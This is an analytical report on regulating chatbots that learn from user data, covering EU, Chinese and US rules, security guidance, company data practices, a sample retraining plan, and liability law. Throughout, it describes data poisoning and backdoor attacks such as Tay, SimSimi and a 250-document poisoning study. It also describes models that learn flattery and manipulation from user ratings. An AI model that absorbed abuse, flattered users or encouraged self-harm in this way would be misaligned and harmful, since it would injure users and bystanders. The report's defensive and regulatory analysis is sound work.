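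Article 8 prohibits the system from producing insults, ethnic hatred and verbal abuse that harms users' dignity or mental health. A company whose chatbot posted what Tay posted would therefore be in breach, whether or not users had dictated the words or taught them to the model. The article also prohibits content that conflicts with "socialist core values" or incites people to overthrow the socialist system, so a company must stop users from teaching its chatbot certain political opinions as well as abuse. Other countries could adopt the rules on cleaning and inspecting data without this list of forbidden content.

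Article 8 also prohibits excessive pandering that makes users emotionally dependent or addicted and damages their real relationships. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to describing the harm that training on users' approval can cause. A violation seems to require all of these conditions, so praising a bad business idea, such as a soggy cereal café, would not be enough. Cheng and colleagues found that participants became less willing to repair a relationship after talking to an affirming chatbot. Such evidence would help a regulator prove damage to relationships, but the regulator would still have to show dependence or addiction.

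Companies must assess a service's safety when they launch it, when new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how they process training data. Routine retraining on user feedback does not clearly trigger a new assessment, although a small update can change a chatbot's behaviour for everyone. Companies must also monitor safety and promptly correct systematic errors, which is a separate duty from the assessment.

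China's fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. Scatter Lab paid about three times that maximum over Lee Luda. The Chinese authorities' power to shut down a service is a much greater threat, and other Chinese laws may carry their own penalties. In the EU, the AI Office supervises chatbots that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply with a decision. For a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is almost €1.4 million a day.

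### How the consent rule narrowed

The draft that China published in December 2025 would have required companies to get separate consent before training on "user interaction data or users' sensitive personal information." In the final version, Article 16 requires separate consent only for interaction data that is sensitive personal information, unless another law provides otherwise. If a woman tells her AI companion in one message that her bus was late and in another that she is being treated for depression, the draft would have required her separate consent to train on both messages, while the final rule requires it only for the one about her health.

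Geopolitechs explained that companies disliked the draft because nearly all Chinese consumer AI products trained on users' data by default and let people opt out. Requiring companies to ask first would have made the data almost impossible to obtain. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) correctly predicted that the authorities might soften the provision because it threatened the competitiveness of Chinese AI.

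The change weakened users' privacy, but it may not have made chatbots more likely to learn abuse. A hostile user who wants to corrupt a chatbot will consent to training. Suppose a service has a million users, 1,000 of them hostile. If the company includes everyone by default and 10% of ordinary users opt out, hostile users make up about 0.1% of those whose data it can use. If it has to ask first, and all the hostile users but only 5% of ordinary users agree, the hostile share rises to about 2%. A strict consent rule can therefore make filtering more important.

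To follow the narrower rule, a company has to find the sensitive messages it must leave out, which means searching people's most intimate conversations. Article 16 also lets users delete their chat history, though not what a model has already learned from it.

### Filtering under China's general rules

Services outside the companion rules still fall under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which apply to generative AI offered to the public in China. Developers must take effective steps to prevent discrimination when they select training data and improve a model, but the *Interim Measures* contain little detail on how to do this.

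The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that took effect in November 2025. It requires developers to filter all training data before use, for example with keywords, classifiers or human spot checks. They should keep records of users' authorisation if they train on what users type. They must also sample each source of data before and after collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

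How the 5% limit affects user data depends on what counts as a source. The standard's examples are a website, a data supplier and a public dataset, but it does not mention users. If all of a chatbot's users count as one source, the limit is severe. About a quarter of what people taught SimSimi was offensive, so the company could not have used any of it, however well it filtered. If each user counts as a source, the limit in effect discards everything from suspicious users, including ratings they gave in good faith.

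The limit gives almost no protection against a small, coordinated attack. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to poison a model. In a set of a million documents, that is 0.025%, so a random sample of 4,000 would contain one of them on average. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring developers to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Developers must deal with any they find, for instance through further training.

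The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of its 31 listed risks, and developers must measure this before any other software alters the answers. A company therefore cannot meet the target by strictly filtering the output of a model that has learned to be abusive. This is a well-designed rule because it tests what the model has learned. But flattery is usually neither illegal nor "unhealthy" in the standard's sense, so a model could pass while agreeing with everything its users said.

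The standard supports official registration and testing, which gives companies a practical reason to follow it. According to an introductory note to the English translation, the authorities may not be able to fully enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese developers compete fiercely.

### The United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI companions, and no federal or state statute appears to set a duty like those in Article 15 or the Chinese rules on training data. States legislate separately and often, so this could change quickly. The laws closest in subject are California's and New York's on companion chatbots, which require the chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI. When a company knows a user is a minor, California also requires it to suggest a break every three hours and to have safeguards against sexual content. As Singer and Sheehan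 and Geopolitechs describe them, neither state's law requires a developer to filter user-supplied training data or to check for feedback loops.

California's law can still affect what developers let their chatbots learn. If users taught a companion chatbot to make sexual remarks and it then made them to a child, the company could have broken the law because its safeguards had failed. The law also lets users sue for damages, which gives companies a reason to prevent such failures but leaves them to choose how. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, asked seven companies how they assess and reduce chatbots' harm to children. That inquiry may reveal bad practices, but it doesn't create a rule about training.

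### Bias, attack, content or consent

The regimes differ most in what has to go wrong before a developer is in breach. The table shows how the main rules apply when hostile users teach a chatbot to be abusive and when sincere users reward it for flattery.

| Rule | Main target | Hostile users teach abuse | Sincere users reward flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(4), high-risk systems only | Faults and biased feedback loops | Probably covered | Covered if the flattery counts as a fault or a bias |
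| AI Act, Article 15(5), high-risk systems only | Attacks | Covered if the users count as unauthorised | Not covered |
| AI Act, ban of December 2026 | Sexual content | Covered only if the abuse is sexual images, video or audio | Not covered |
| China's companion rules | Content, poisoning, dependence and consent | Covered | Covered if it causes dependence and damages relationships |
| China's data standard | Content and consent | Covered | Mostly not covered |
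| California and New York companion laws | Disclosure and users' safety | No duty about training | No duty about training |

Under a rule about attacks, a regulator must decide who counts as an attacker, which is difficult when a company has invited the public to teach its chatbot. A rule about consent protects people whose messages the company uses, but not people the chatbot later insults. China's content rules avoid both problems, but they prohibit abusive output outright, and no filter can guarantee that a chatbot will never produce it.

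The EU's ban on sexual material uses a better test. A developer who did not intend the harm breaches the ban only if the harm was foreseeable and the safeguards were inadequate. Lawmakers could apply the same test to other serious harms. A regulator judging another case like Tay would then have to decide whether racist posts were foreseeable and whether the company had taken reasonable precautions against them, but not whether the users were authorised.

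## What do published guidance and company practice treat as reasonable?

The EU's ban on sexual material calls for adequate safeguards but doesn't specify which ones are enough. Three non-binding official guides describe possible measures in more detail. Companies' published policies show what is normal in the industry, which may not be careful enough.

### Three guides and their intended readers

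Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), wrote a guide to help companies meet the robustness requirement in Article 15 of the EU AI Act while they wait for official technical standards. The guide addresses high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover most chatbots, but it has a section on systems that continue to learn. AESIA includes in this category both systems that learn automatically during use and systems that a developer retrains through an update process. Nolte and colleagues read the Act's duty about feedback loops more narrowly, but if regulators follow AESIA's view, a developer cannot avoid that duty by switching to batch retraining.

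The US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly produced *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), recommends the guide to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. These organisations mainly need to keep outsiders from tampering with their data, whereas a chatbot's developer invites outsiders to supply data.

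The third guide is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from NIST, the US standards institute. It classifies attacks on AI systems and describes the known defences and their weaknesses. It does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how the system is used. It also excludes faults that arise without an attacker, and so most of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

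### Where data come from and who can change them

NSA asks organisations to record where their data came from and every later change, in a log that people can add to but not alter. Whoever changes the data adds a digital signature, a code that identifies the signer and reveals any later tampering. This applies to both documents and the human feedback used in reinforcement learning. NSA also asks organisations to verify the database before each training run and, if the check fails, to abandon the run and audit the data.

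These measures, together with limits on who can access the data, protect against an intruder or a dishonest employee. They do not stop a hostile user, because a signature on an abusive message proves only that nobody has altered it. The NSA also advises using data only from authoritative sources where possible, which would exclude almost everything users write.

Records of where training data came from are still useful once a fault appears. If they show which account sent each message, the developer can find everything else the same attacker contributed. Vassilev and colleagues describe a related technique, poison forensics, which traces an attack on a finished model back to the training examples that caused it.

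### Anomaly checks

The NSA recommends searching for statistically unusual data and cleaning the training set before "each and every" process that adjusts a model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe a cleaning method that adds a single example to the training data, trains the model, and rejects the example if accuracy falls. This is slow with millions of messages, and it does not detect flattery unless the accuracy test measures it.

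Cleaning data works better when attackers control a large share of it than when they add a few inconspicuous examples. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks on a few chosen subjects "notoriously challenging" to defend against. They recommend limiting access and recording where data comes from, as well as cleaning it.

One recommendation in the NSA's guide is to add enough clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, provided that the poisoned ones are few. This now looks unreliable, because the attack that Souly and colleagues tested needed no more poisoned documents even when there was far more clean text.

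As a rule of thumb, the same guide treats slow changes as probable data drift (a gradual change in what people send, such as new slang) and abrupt changes as probable attacks. For a chatbot, this rule could be wrong in both cases. GPT-4o became noticeably more flattering after a single update, without any attack, and a patient group could spread its abuse over months.

Vassilev and colleagues give Tay as the first real-world example of poisoning and say it updated in real time from its conversations. But Tay may have learned nothing from its attackers, so the guide's other examples illustrate the danger better. Attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, so that it would misclassify them. Both attacks relied on the system learning from new submissions.

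### Tests, monitoring and rollback

The NSA advises keeping training and evaluation data completely separate, and rechecking the model whenever it takes in new data or user feedback. AESIA asks developers to set minimum acceptable scores and update their documentation after each retraining. It also recommends canary deployment, in which a small group of users gets the new version first.

AESIA warns about catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old ability while learning a new one. To detect this, AESIA recommends measuring backward transfer, the effect of new training on earlier tasks. A developer that still tested refusals would find poor backward transfer in a chatbot that had become better at comforting people but no longer refused to help them hurt themselves.

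According to Vassilev and colleagues, developers can usually detect an attack that damages the whole model from its ordinary performance scores after release. A model that misbehaves on only one subject can still score well on average. If monitoring finds a problem, the Spanish guide's procedure is for the system to alert the responsible staff and shut itself down if nobody responds within a time the developer has set as safe.

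AESIA is also the most specific about recovery. It asks for automatic backups of models, data and logs, tools to restore them, and a count of failed restorations. NSA's ten general practices do not include restoring an earlier model, although the signed data revisions it recommends would help a developer reconstruct an earlier training set. Vassilev and colleagues discuss repairing a poisoned model by removing parts of its network or training it further, but the GPT-4o episode showed that a developer may need to act before understanding the fault.

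All three guides recommend tracking where data comes from and monitoring performance. None gives a general figure for how much abuse may remain after filtering, how unusual a message must be before the developer removes it, or how much worse a new version may score. The NSA calls filtering the data for large general-purpose models "a best-effort endeavor" and considers it impractical to prescribe precise methods.

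Published guidance offers even less help with sincere users who reward bad answers. The feedback example in AESIA's guide is a system that identifies false police reports. Officers correct its mistakes, and the developer adds anonymised versions of the corrected reports to later training data. This is sensible because officers can investigate what happened and generally have no reason to mislead the system. If a man thanks a companion chatbot for agreeing that his sister is to blame, his feedback is less reliable because he has neither investigated nor heard her side.

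### What companies say they do with chats

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describe how the companies use chats from personal accounts. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) independently compares 28 policies and help pages from six American companies, mostly as they stood in May 2025. The table combines the companies' 2026 pages with Claude's retention periods from that comparison.

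| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company may train on chats | By default | While "Keep Activity" is on | If the user allows it |
| How to stop | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Turn off the training setting |
| What a rating or other feedback may add after opting out | The whole conversation | The last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files | Material sent through the thumbs buttons |
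| Stated protection of personal data | Reduces personal information before training | Detaches chats from accounts before outside reviewers see them | Detaches user IDs, and filters or obscures sensitive data |
| How long chats are kept | Temporary chats up to 30 days; training data as long as "reasonably necessary" | 18 months by default; reviewed chats up to three years; 72 hours if "Keep Activity" is off | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |

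The opt-outs have other exceptions. OpenAI may train on sessions in a special-access programme for sensitive security work even if the user has turned training off. If Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a conversation, the company may use it to improve its internal safety models, even if the user has opted out. The second exception makes sense because hostile users could otherwise withhold the most useful examples of abuse by opting out.

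When the companies describe filtering chats, they mostly mean removing personal details. OpenAI describes filters for hate speech and adult content in public web pages, but not in users' chats. It may well filter chats too, but users cannot tell from the companies' descriptions whether anyone removes abuse or false ratings before training.

Google says human reviewers look at a subset of chats, judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Such reviewers can catch a flattering answer that the user liked, if they are told to look for flattery. But users lose some privacy, because deleting a chat does not delete the copy that a reviewer has seen.

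### Stated policy and verified practice

King and colleagues concluded that all six companies, which also include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, appear to train on consumer chats by default. They inferred this for Amazon from a notice in its chatbot, because its written policies did not mention training on chats. Only Microsoft specifically said that it removed details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training.

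Anthropic's pages describe training on users' data as something users choose to allow, while King and colleagues count it as a default since a policy change in autumn 2025. Anthropic moved the start date of that change from 28 September to 8 October. Both accounts could be accurate if the company asks users to choose but presets the switch to "on". The difference matters because most people don't change defaults.

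The comparison examined what companies write, not what their systems do, and outsiders have verified little of their privacy measures or filtering. Some of the available evidence is discouraging. Contract workers told reporters that they routinely saw information identifying Meta's users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats. Scatter Lab's assurances about Lee Luda's data had proved wrong. Meta's researchers did publish their filtering methods and results for BlenderBot, but it was a research chatbot.

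Written policies still have some force because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require companies to follow their stated data practices. King and colleagues note that the FTC has made three companies delete both personal data and the algorithms they trained on it. But the FTC cannot use this power to make a company remove abuse from its training data if the company never said it would.

Common practice is also weak evidence of what is reasonable. All six companies benefit from training by default, so their shared practice does not show that it is good for users. King and colleagues recommend that companies ask users first, and point out that business customers already get this protection.

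### A companion app that retrains every month

Suppose a companion app has 200,000 adult users who average one conversation a day each, and its developer wants to retrain the model every month on their chats and ratings. The app is probably not high-risk under EU law, but the developer can still adopt measures from the Spanish guide.

The developer first asks users for permission to use their messages and leaves the setting off until they agree, as King and colleagues recommend. A clear request prevents the failure that led to Scatter Lab's fine. The developer then removes names and contact details and replaces each account's ID with a random code. It stores each message with that code, the date, and the version of the model that replied. This follows the NSA's advice on tracking where data comes from, and lets the developer find an attacker's other messages without showing reviewers a name.

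Only a few employees can change the stored data, and each signs their changes. This measure, also from the NSA, guards against somebody reversing the ratings after the filter has checked them.

The cut-off date matters too. If hostile users know that the developer copies the chats on the last evening of each month, they can send their abuse that afternoon, leaving little time for anyone to report it. NSA describes a similar attack on Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages at known times. NSA's remedies are to make the timing less predictable and to allow time for review. The app's developer can pick the cut-off at random and wait a week before training, so that people have time to report suspicious accounts.

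The developer uses that week to filter the data, following the NSA's advice to clean data before every training run. It looks for near-identical messages, sudden bursts of ratings, and groups of new accounts that write about the same person. These checks target coordinated abuse, but they also flag honest people. A widower who writes about his wife 40 times in one night is unusual, and the app should not learn to ignore people like him. Someone must examine a sample of what the filter removes, and the developer must set its own threshold because the guides do not supply one.

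Before training, the developer decides what counts as success. Users may reward a companion chatbot for telling them that it misses them or that their friends do not understand them, so the developer can limit how much ratings count and avoid treating longer conversations as better. AESIA repeats the AI Act's requirement that developers reduce harmful feedback loops, but the techniques it suggests mostly concern drift and forgetting. The reasons for limiting the influence of ratings and conversation length come from the GPT-4o case and the experiments with simulated users.

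The developer then tests the new version on conversations from people whose chats are always kept out of training. NSA recommends this separation, which stops the model from doing well merely because it has seen the answers. The test should include users who seek approval for a harmful decision as well as users who try to provoke abuse.

The developer should also compare each version with a fixed minimum, as AESIA advises, and not only with the previous month's version. Suppose 1% of the current model's test answers are harmful, and the developer accepts any monthly update that raises that share by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Every update could pass for a year while the share rose to 3.4%.

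If the model passes, the developer releases it to 1% of users for a week. AESIA recommends this step, called a canary deployment, which can reveal faults that appear only in real use. The 2,000 people in the group will have about 14,000 conversations. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations should appear about 14 times, but one that occurs once in 50,000 will probably not appear, though it would occur about four times a day after full release. A canary deployment therefore cannot replace monitoring, and it can reveal only faults that someone looks for.

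The developer samples conversations and gives users a way to report harm that is separate from the thumbs buttons. Alerts go to staff with the authority to withdraw the model. If they do not respond in time, the app automatically returns to the previous version. This adapts the shutdown that AESIA recommends, because suddenly losing a companion could distress people who depend on it.

Rollback works only if the developer has kept the old weights, instructions and software, and has practised restoring them. AESIA's guide addresses this with backups and restoration checks. The developer also sets aside the month's training data and all conversations with the faulty version until it has traced the fault, using the records it made when collecting the data. It has to deal separately with any memories the faulty version saved about users, because restoring the weights does not erase them.

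AESIA also asks providers to keep a public database of lessons learned from failures. A small company may hesitate to publish its mistakes, but developers of other companion apps will face many of the same problems.

### If the app serves children

Children cannot legally consent to training on their chats, so the simplest change is not to train on those chats. King and colleagues report that Microsoft excluded users under 18 from Copilot's training data, while Google trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not explain how they treated teenagers' chats, suggesting that they probably trained on them by default. OpenAI now lets parents control the training setting on a teenager's account, but only if they have linked it to their own.

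Excluding children's chats requires knowing which users are children. King and colleagues note that Anthropic did not accept users under 18 but did not require users to verify their age. Some children will use an app meant for adults, so a cautious developer will exclude chats from any account that seems likely to belong to a child.

A model that never learns from children still has to be safe for them. The developer needs tests designed by people who understand children, because adults' conversations will not show how the model answers a 12-year-old who asks it to keep a secret from her parents. Adults should get each new version first, and children only after it has passed these tests. Any trial with children should be small, closely supervised and subject to parents' permission. Output filters should also be stricter for children, since the app may still give them adult replies that it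 learned from adults.

### If the app updates several times a day

At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, the app would release about 146 versions a month. The NSA's advice to clean the data before every training run and check the model whenever feedback enters it would still apply each time. If a person needed two hours to review each version, the reviews would take 292 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time employees. The company could afford that, but it could not test each version with a canary group for a week before releasing the next.

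Automatic tests are faster, but their errors cause more trouble when updates are frequent. If a test wrongly rejects 1% of good versions, monthly updates would produce about one false alarm every eight years. With 146 updates a month, there would be one or two every month, and tired staff might begin to ignore them. Small declines would also accumulate much faster, making it even more important to compare each version with a fixed minimum.

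The developer could update the model often and still hold each message for a week before training on it. This would leave time for reports and investigation, but the model would always be learning from reactions to versions the company had already replaced, which removes much of the benefit of frequent updates. Programmers can gain from a coding model that improves within the day, but a lonely person has little need for a companion whose character changes several times a day. The developer of a companion app would therefore do better to make urgent corrections through the system prompt or output filters, which are easy to reverse, and change the weights only once a month.

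## Who is liable when a system has learned to cause harm?

A developer can follow every published guide and still be sued if its chatbot injures somebody. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the developer was careless. In a strict liability claim they don't, but they usually have to show that the product was defective. Lawyers often bring both claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT coached him, and their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI includes both.

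Suppose pupils teach a companion chatbot to abuse a classmate, as Irish children did with SimSimi. The chatbot repeats the abuse to anyone who mentions her, and although she has never used the app, she develops depression that needs treatment. Whether the developer owes her anything depends partly on the kind of legal claim she brings.

### Proving negligence

In English and American law, a person suing a developer for negligence must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury is of a kind the law compensates.

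The fact that she never used the app matters little to the first question, because negligence law has long protected bystanders. But courts more readily recognise a duty to prevent bodily injury than one to prevent purely psychological harm. Many claims about abusive chatbots can also fail on the fourth question because the harm is purely psychological. English courts generally require a recognised psychiatric illness, such as depression, rather than distress alone. American states differ, and some add conditions such as physical contact or danger.

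Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have done. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. A precaution is due when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that reviewing everything a bot posts on its first day would cost $50,000, and that without the review there is a 10% chance of a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000, which exceeds $50,000, so omitting the review is a breach.

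This assumes that the review would remove the whole risk. More exactly, the burden has to be less than the expected loss the precaution would prevent. Reviewers who stopped 80% of the harm would save $160,000, still far more than they cost. If they stopped only 20%, they would save $40,000, and the developer could reasonably spend the money on something better.

### Why the numbers are hard to know

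In this example, the developer owes a perfect review if the chance of harm is above 2.5%. A court that put the chance at 2% would excuse the developer, but one that put it at 10% would not. For cars or ladders, accident records help settle such disagreements. A learning system has no comparable record, because each version is new and its behaviour depends on what people will teach it. Attackers also change their methods once they see what a filter blocks, and publicity changes how many attackers there are. Far fewer people tried to provoke BlenderBot 3 during its quiet trial than after newspapers wrote about it.

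The relevant probability is the chance that releasing a version of the system will cause harm, not the chance that a single conversation will. If a fault causes one serious injury in every ten million conversations, a chatbot with ten million conversations a day would injure about one person daily. If the company took four days to notice the fault and restore an earlier version, and a court valued each injury at $500,000, the loss would be about $2 million.

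The loss is no easier to estimate, because nobody has a reliable price for racist abuse that thousands of people read, or for a false belief that ends a marriage. Since every user gets the same weights, many injuries tend to happen at once, so a developer cannot count on the losses being spread out over time.

The burden of filtering includes effects on users as well as reviewers' wages. Reviewers read private conversations, and strict filters discard harmless messages, sometimes disproportionately from people who write in a minority dialect. A court that ignored these effects would demand too much filtering.

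Courts seldom do this arithmetic, and mostly use the formula to organise the arguments. They judge the risk by what a reasonable developer would have known at the time, regardless of what the developer being sued believed. Published experiments have shown models learning to manipulate users who rewarded them, so a low estimate of *P* is now harder to defend.

### What industry custom proves

A developer may argue in its defence that it did what its competitors do. Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence in 1932, in a case about tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios, but Hand held the tugs' owners responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

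Industry custom is still evidence of what precautions are reasonable. If no company reviews every message before training, such a review may be impractical. A developer that skips a precaution its competitors take is in a worse position, because they have shown that it is affordable. Bryson's complaint that other makers of Twitter bots had better practices than Microsoft would have helped someone suing over Tay.

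Companies publish so little about how they filter chats for abuse that neither side in a lawsuit could easily prove what is customary. Official guides can partly make up for this as evidence of reasonable care, although they do not bind the court.

### Would the precaution have worked?

The girl must next show that reasonable care would have prevented her injury. If the chatbot stores replies as SimSimi did, the developer's records may contain the sentence her classmates taught the chatbot, and a check on new replies would have caught it.

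Harm from a model's weights is much harder to trace. It is still uncertain how much users' ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, and a claimant would need stronger evidence than OpenAI has published.

A careless developer can escape liability if the precaution it skipped would have failed. Removing tens of thousands of suspicious answer pairs from OLMo 3's training data barely changed the model's tendency to abandon correct answers. A developer sued for not filtering its data to prevent such a tendency could fairly argue that filtering would have made no difference. The claimant would then have to identify another precaution the developer skipped, such as testing for the tendency before release.

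### Does users' abuse let the developer off?

The developer could argue that the pupils caused the harm. Courts often treat a third party's deliberate wrongdoing as breaking the chain of causation. If a burglar stabs someone with a kitchen knife, the victim cannot usually sue the company that made the knife.

The argument fails when the wrongdoing is what the defendant should have guarded against. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, applies this exception even to crimes. British cases make a similar distinction. In 1970 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Home Office could be liable after young offenders escaped from an island camp, allegedly while their guards slept, and damaged a yacht. In 1987 it rejected a claim against the owner of an empty cinema after intruders started a fire that spread to neighbouring buildings.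 The owner had not known that people were lighting fires there.

A developer that invites anonymous strangers to teach its chatbot is more like the guards, because abuse by strangers is the main reason to filter what they teach. It need not have predicted which words they would use, and since Tay it can hardly claim that it did not know of the danger. The developer would be closer to the cinema's owner if the pupils had used a poisoning method that no researcher had yet described and that the ordinary precautions it neglected would not have stopped.

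Users who sincerely give a thumbs up to flattering answers do not break the chain of causation. They have done nothing wrong, so the developer cannot shift the blame to them. The claimant's difficulty is proving that the ratings trained the model to flatter and that the flattery caused an injury.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) shows how a developer may contest causation. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Such a history makes causation harder to prove, but it does not rule out liability, since a defendant can make an existing illness worse.

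### Strict liability for software in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products first placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Software counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, as does a free app if a business supplies it. The directive treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

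Information, by contrast, is not a product, so a reader injured by a mistake in an e-book cannot use these rules. The position is less clear when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. The developer could argue that the answer is information, and the claimant could reply that the defect lies in the software that generated it. The claimant's argument seems stronger for a learned fault, because one of the directive's explanatory recitals sets out an expectation that manufacturers will design software and algorithms to prevent "hazardous product behaviour".

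Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The recital on hazardous behaviour adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Recitals guide courts but are not binding, so unexpected behaviour is not automatically a defect.

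Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include misuse by children. A warning such as SimSimi's notice that "perfect safety cannot be guaranteed" does not make an unsafe product safe, and a developer cannot exclude its liability in its terms of service. If a company builds its chatbot on another company's defective model, an injured person may be able to claim from both. A disclaimer like Boyfriend Maker's, which put sole responsibility on the supplier of its chat engine, would therefore not defeat the person's claim.

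The pupils' malice matters less under Article 13 than in a negligence claim. Courts may not reduce a manufacturer's liability just because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. They may reduce it if the injured person was at fault, for instance if the girl had taught the chatbot the abuse herself.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include training records and test results. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose this evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. For a high-risk system, Article 15 of the AI Act may serve as such a rule once it applies.

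Another presumption is useful when nobody can easily explain what a model has learned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, without explaining how the model works. The developer may then try to prove the opposite.

### Faults that appear after release

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control for as long as the service runs. The developer therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that the chatbot was harmless until users taught it to cause harm.

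It matters little here whether the system picked up the abuse through online learning or batch retraining, although the distinction may matter under the AI Act. In both cases, the fault lies in software that the developer controls.

Older chatbots may also come under the new rules. A product already on the market remains under the 1985 rules, but the recitals treat a substantially modified product as newly supplied when the modification happens, even if continuous learning caused it. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

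- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new danger, changes the nature of the danger or increases the risk.

If a developer documented before release that users might teach its chatbot to be abusive, it could argue that it had foreseen the change and that the old rules therefore still apply. But in a negligence case, the same document would be strong evidence against the developer.

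### The defence that nobody could have known

Even a developer that remains in control of its system is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a start-up cannot defend itself by saying it had not read the research.

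Suppose a company releases a learning chatbot in 2027, and in 2028 researchers first show that a certain kind of harmless-looking feedback makes such systems encourage self-harm. The company might have a defence for an injury in 2027. It should not have one for an injury in 2029 if it was still running the chatbot, because under the recitals, knowledge that emerges while the company still controls the product also counts.

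Whether the defence applies depends largely on what a court treats as the defect. The particular habit the chatbot learned may well have been undiscoverable before it appeared, but a training process that lets strangers' feedback change the chatbot without adequate checks has been discoverable for years. Treating the training process as the defect fits the recital about unexpected behaviour better, since otherwise a manufacturer could escape liability by building something nobody can predict. But this reading should not turn every unknown effect of training into a known defect, or the defence would be useless for learning systems.

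The defence also varies between countries. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland, but not in Germany, for the same undiscoverable fault.

### Which injuries count

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Personal injury includes damage to psychological health if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Privacy infringements, discrimination and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves.

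| Harm | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| People read racist insults like Tay's and are offended | Not covered |
| A girl develops diagnosed depression after a chatbot repeats abuse about her | Covered if she proves the defect and the link |
| A chatbot reveals someone's private messages | Not covered by itself, but privacy law may apply |
| A man loses his savings on a bad business idea that a chatbot praised | Not covered |
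| A faulty AI agent deletes family photographs that have no backup | Covered |

A claim over Tay's insults would probably fail for lack of damage, even if a court found the bot defective. Offence, humiliation and discrimination are serious harms, but they are not medical conditions. A reader who became ill would have to prove that Tay's tweets, among everything else they read and experienced, had caused the illness. The girl in the example has better evidence, because the abuse was about her, continued for some time and preceded a diagnosis. If she proves an injury that the directive covers, she can also claim for pain and suffering where her country's law allows it.

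### Which countries are ready

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more with draft laws. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since passed a new product liability law, according to the coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, had announced the parliamentary vote for 8 October. The technology site ifun.de reported that the German rules would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is late, as its government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*).

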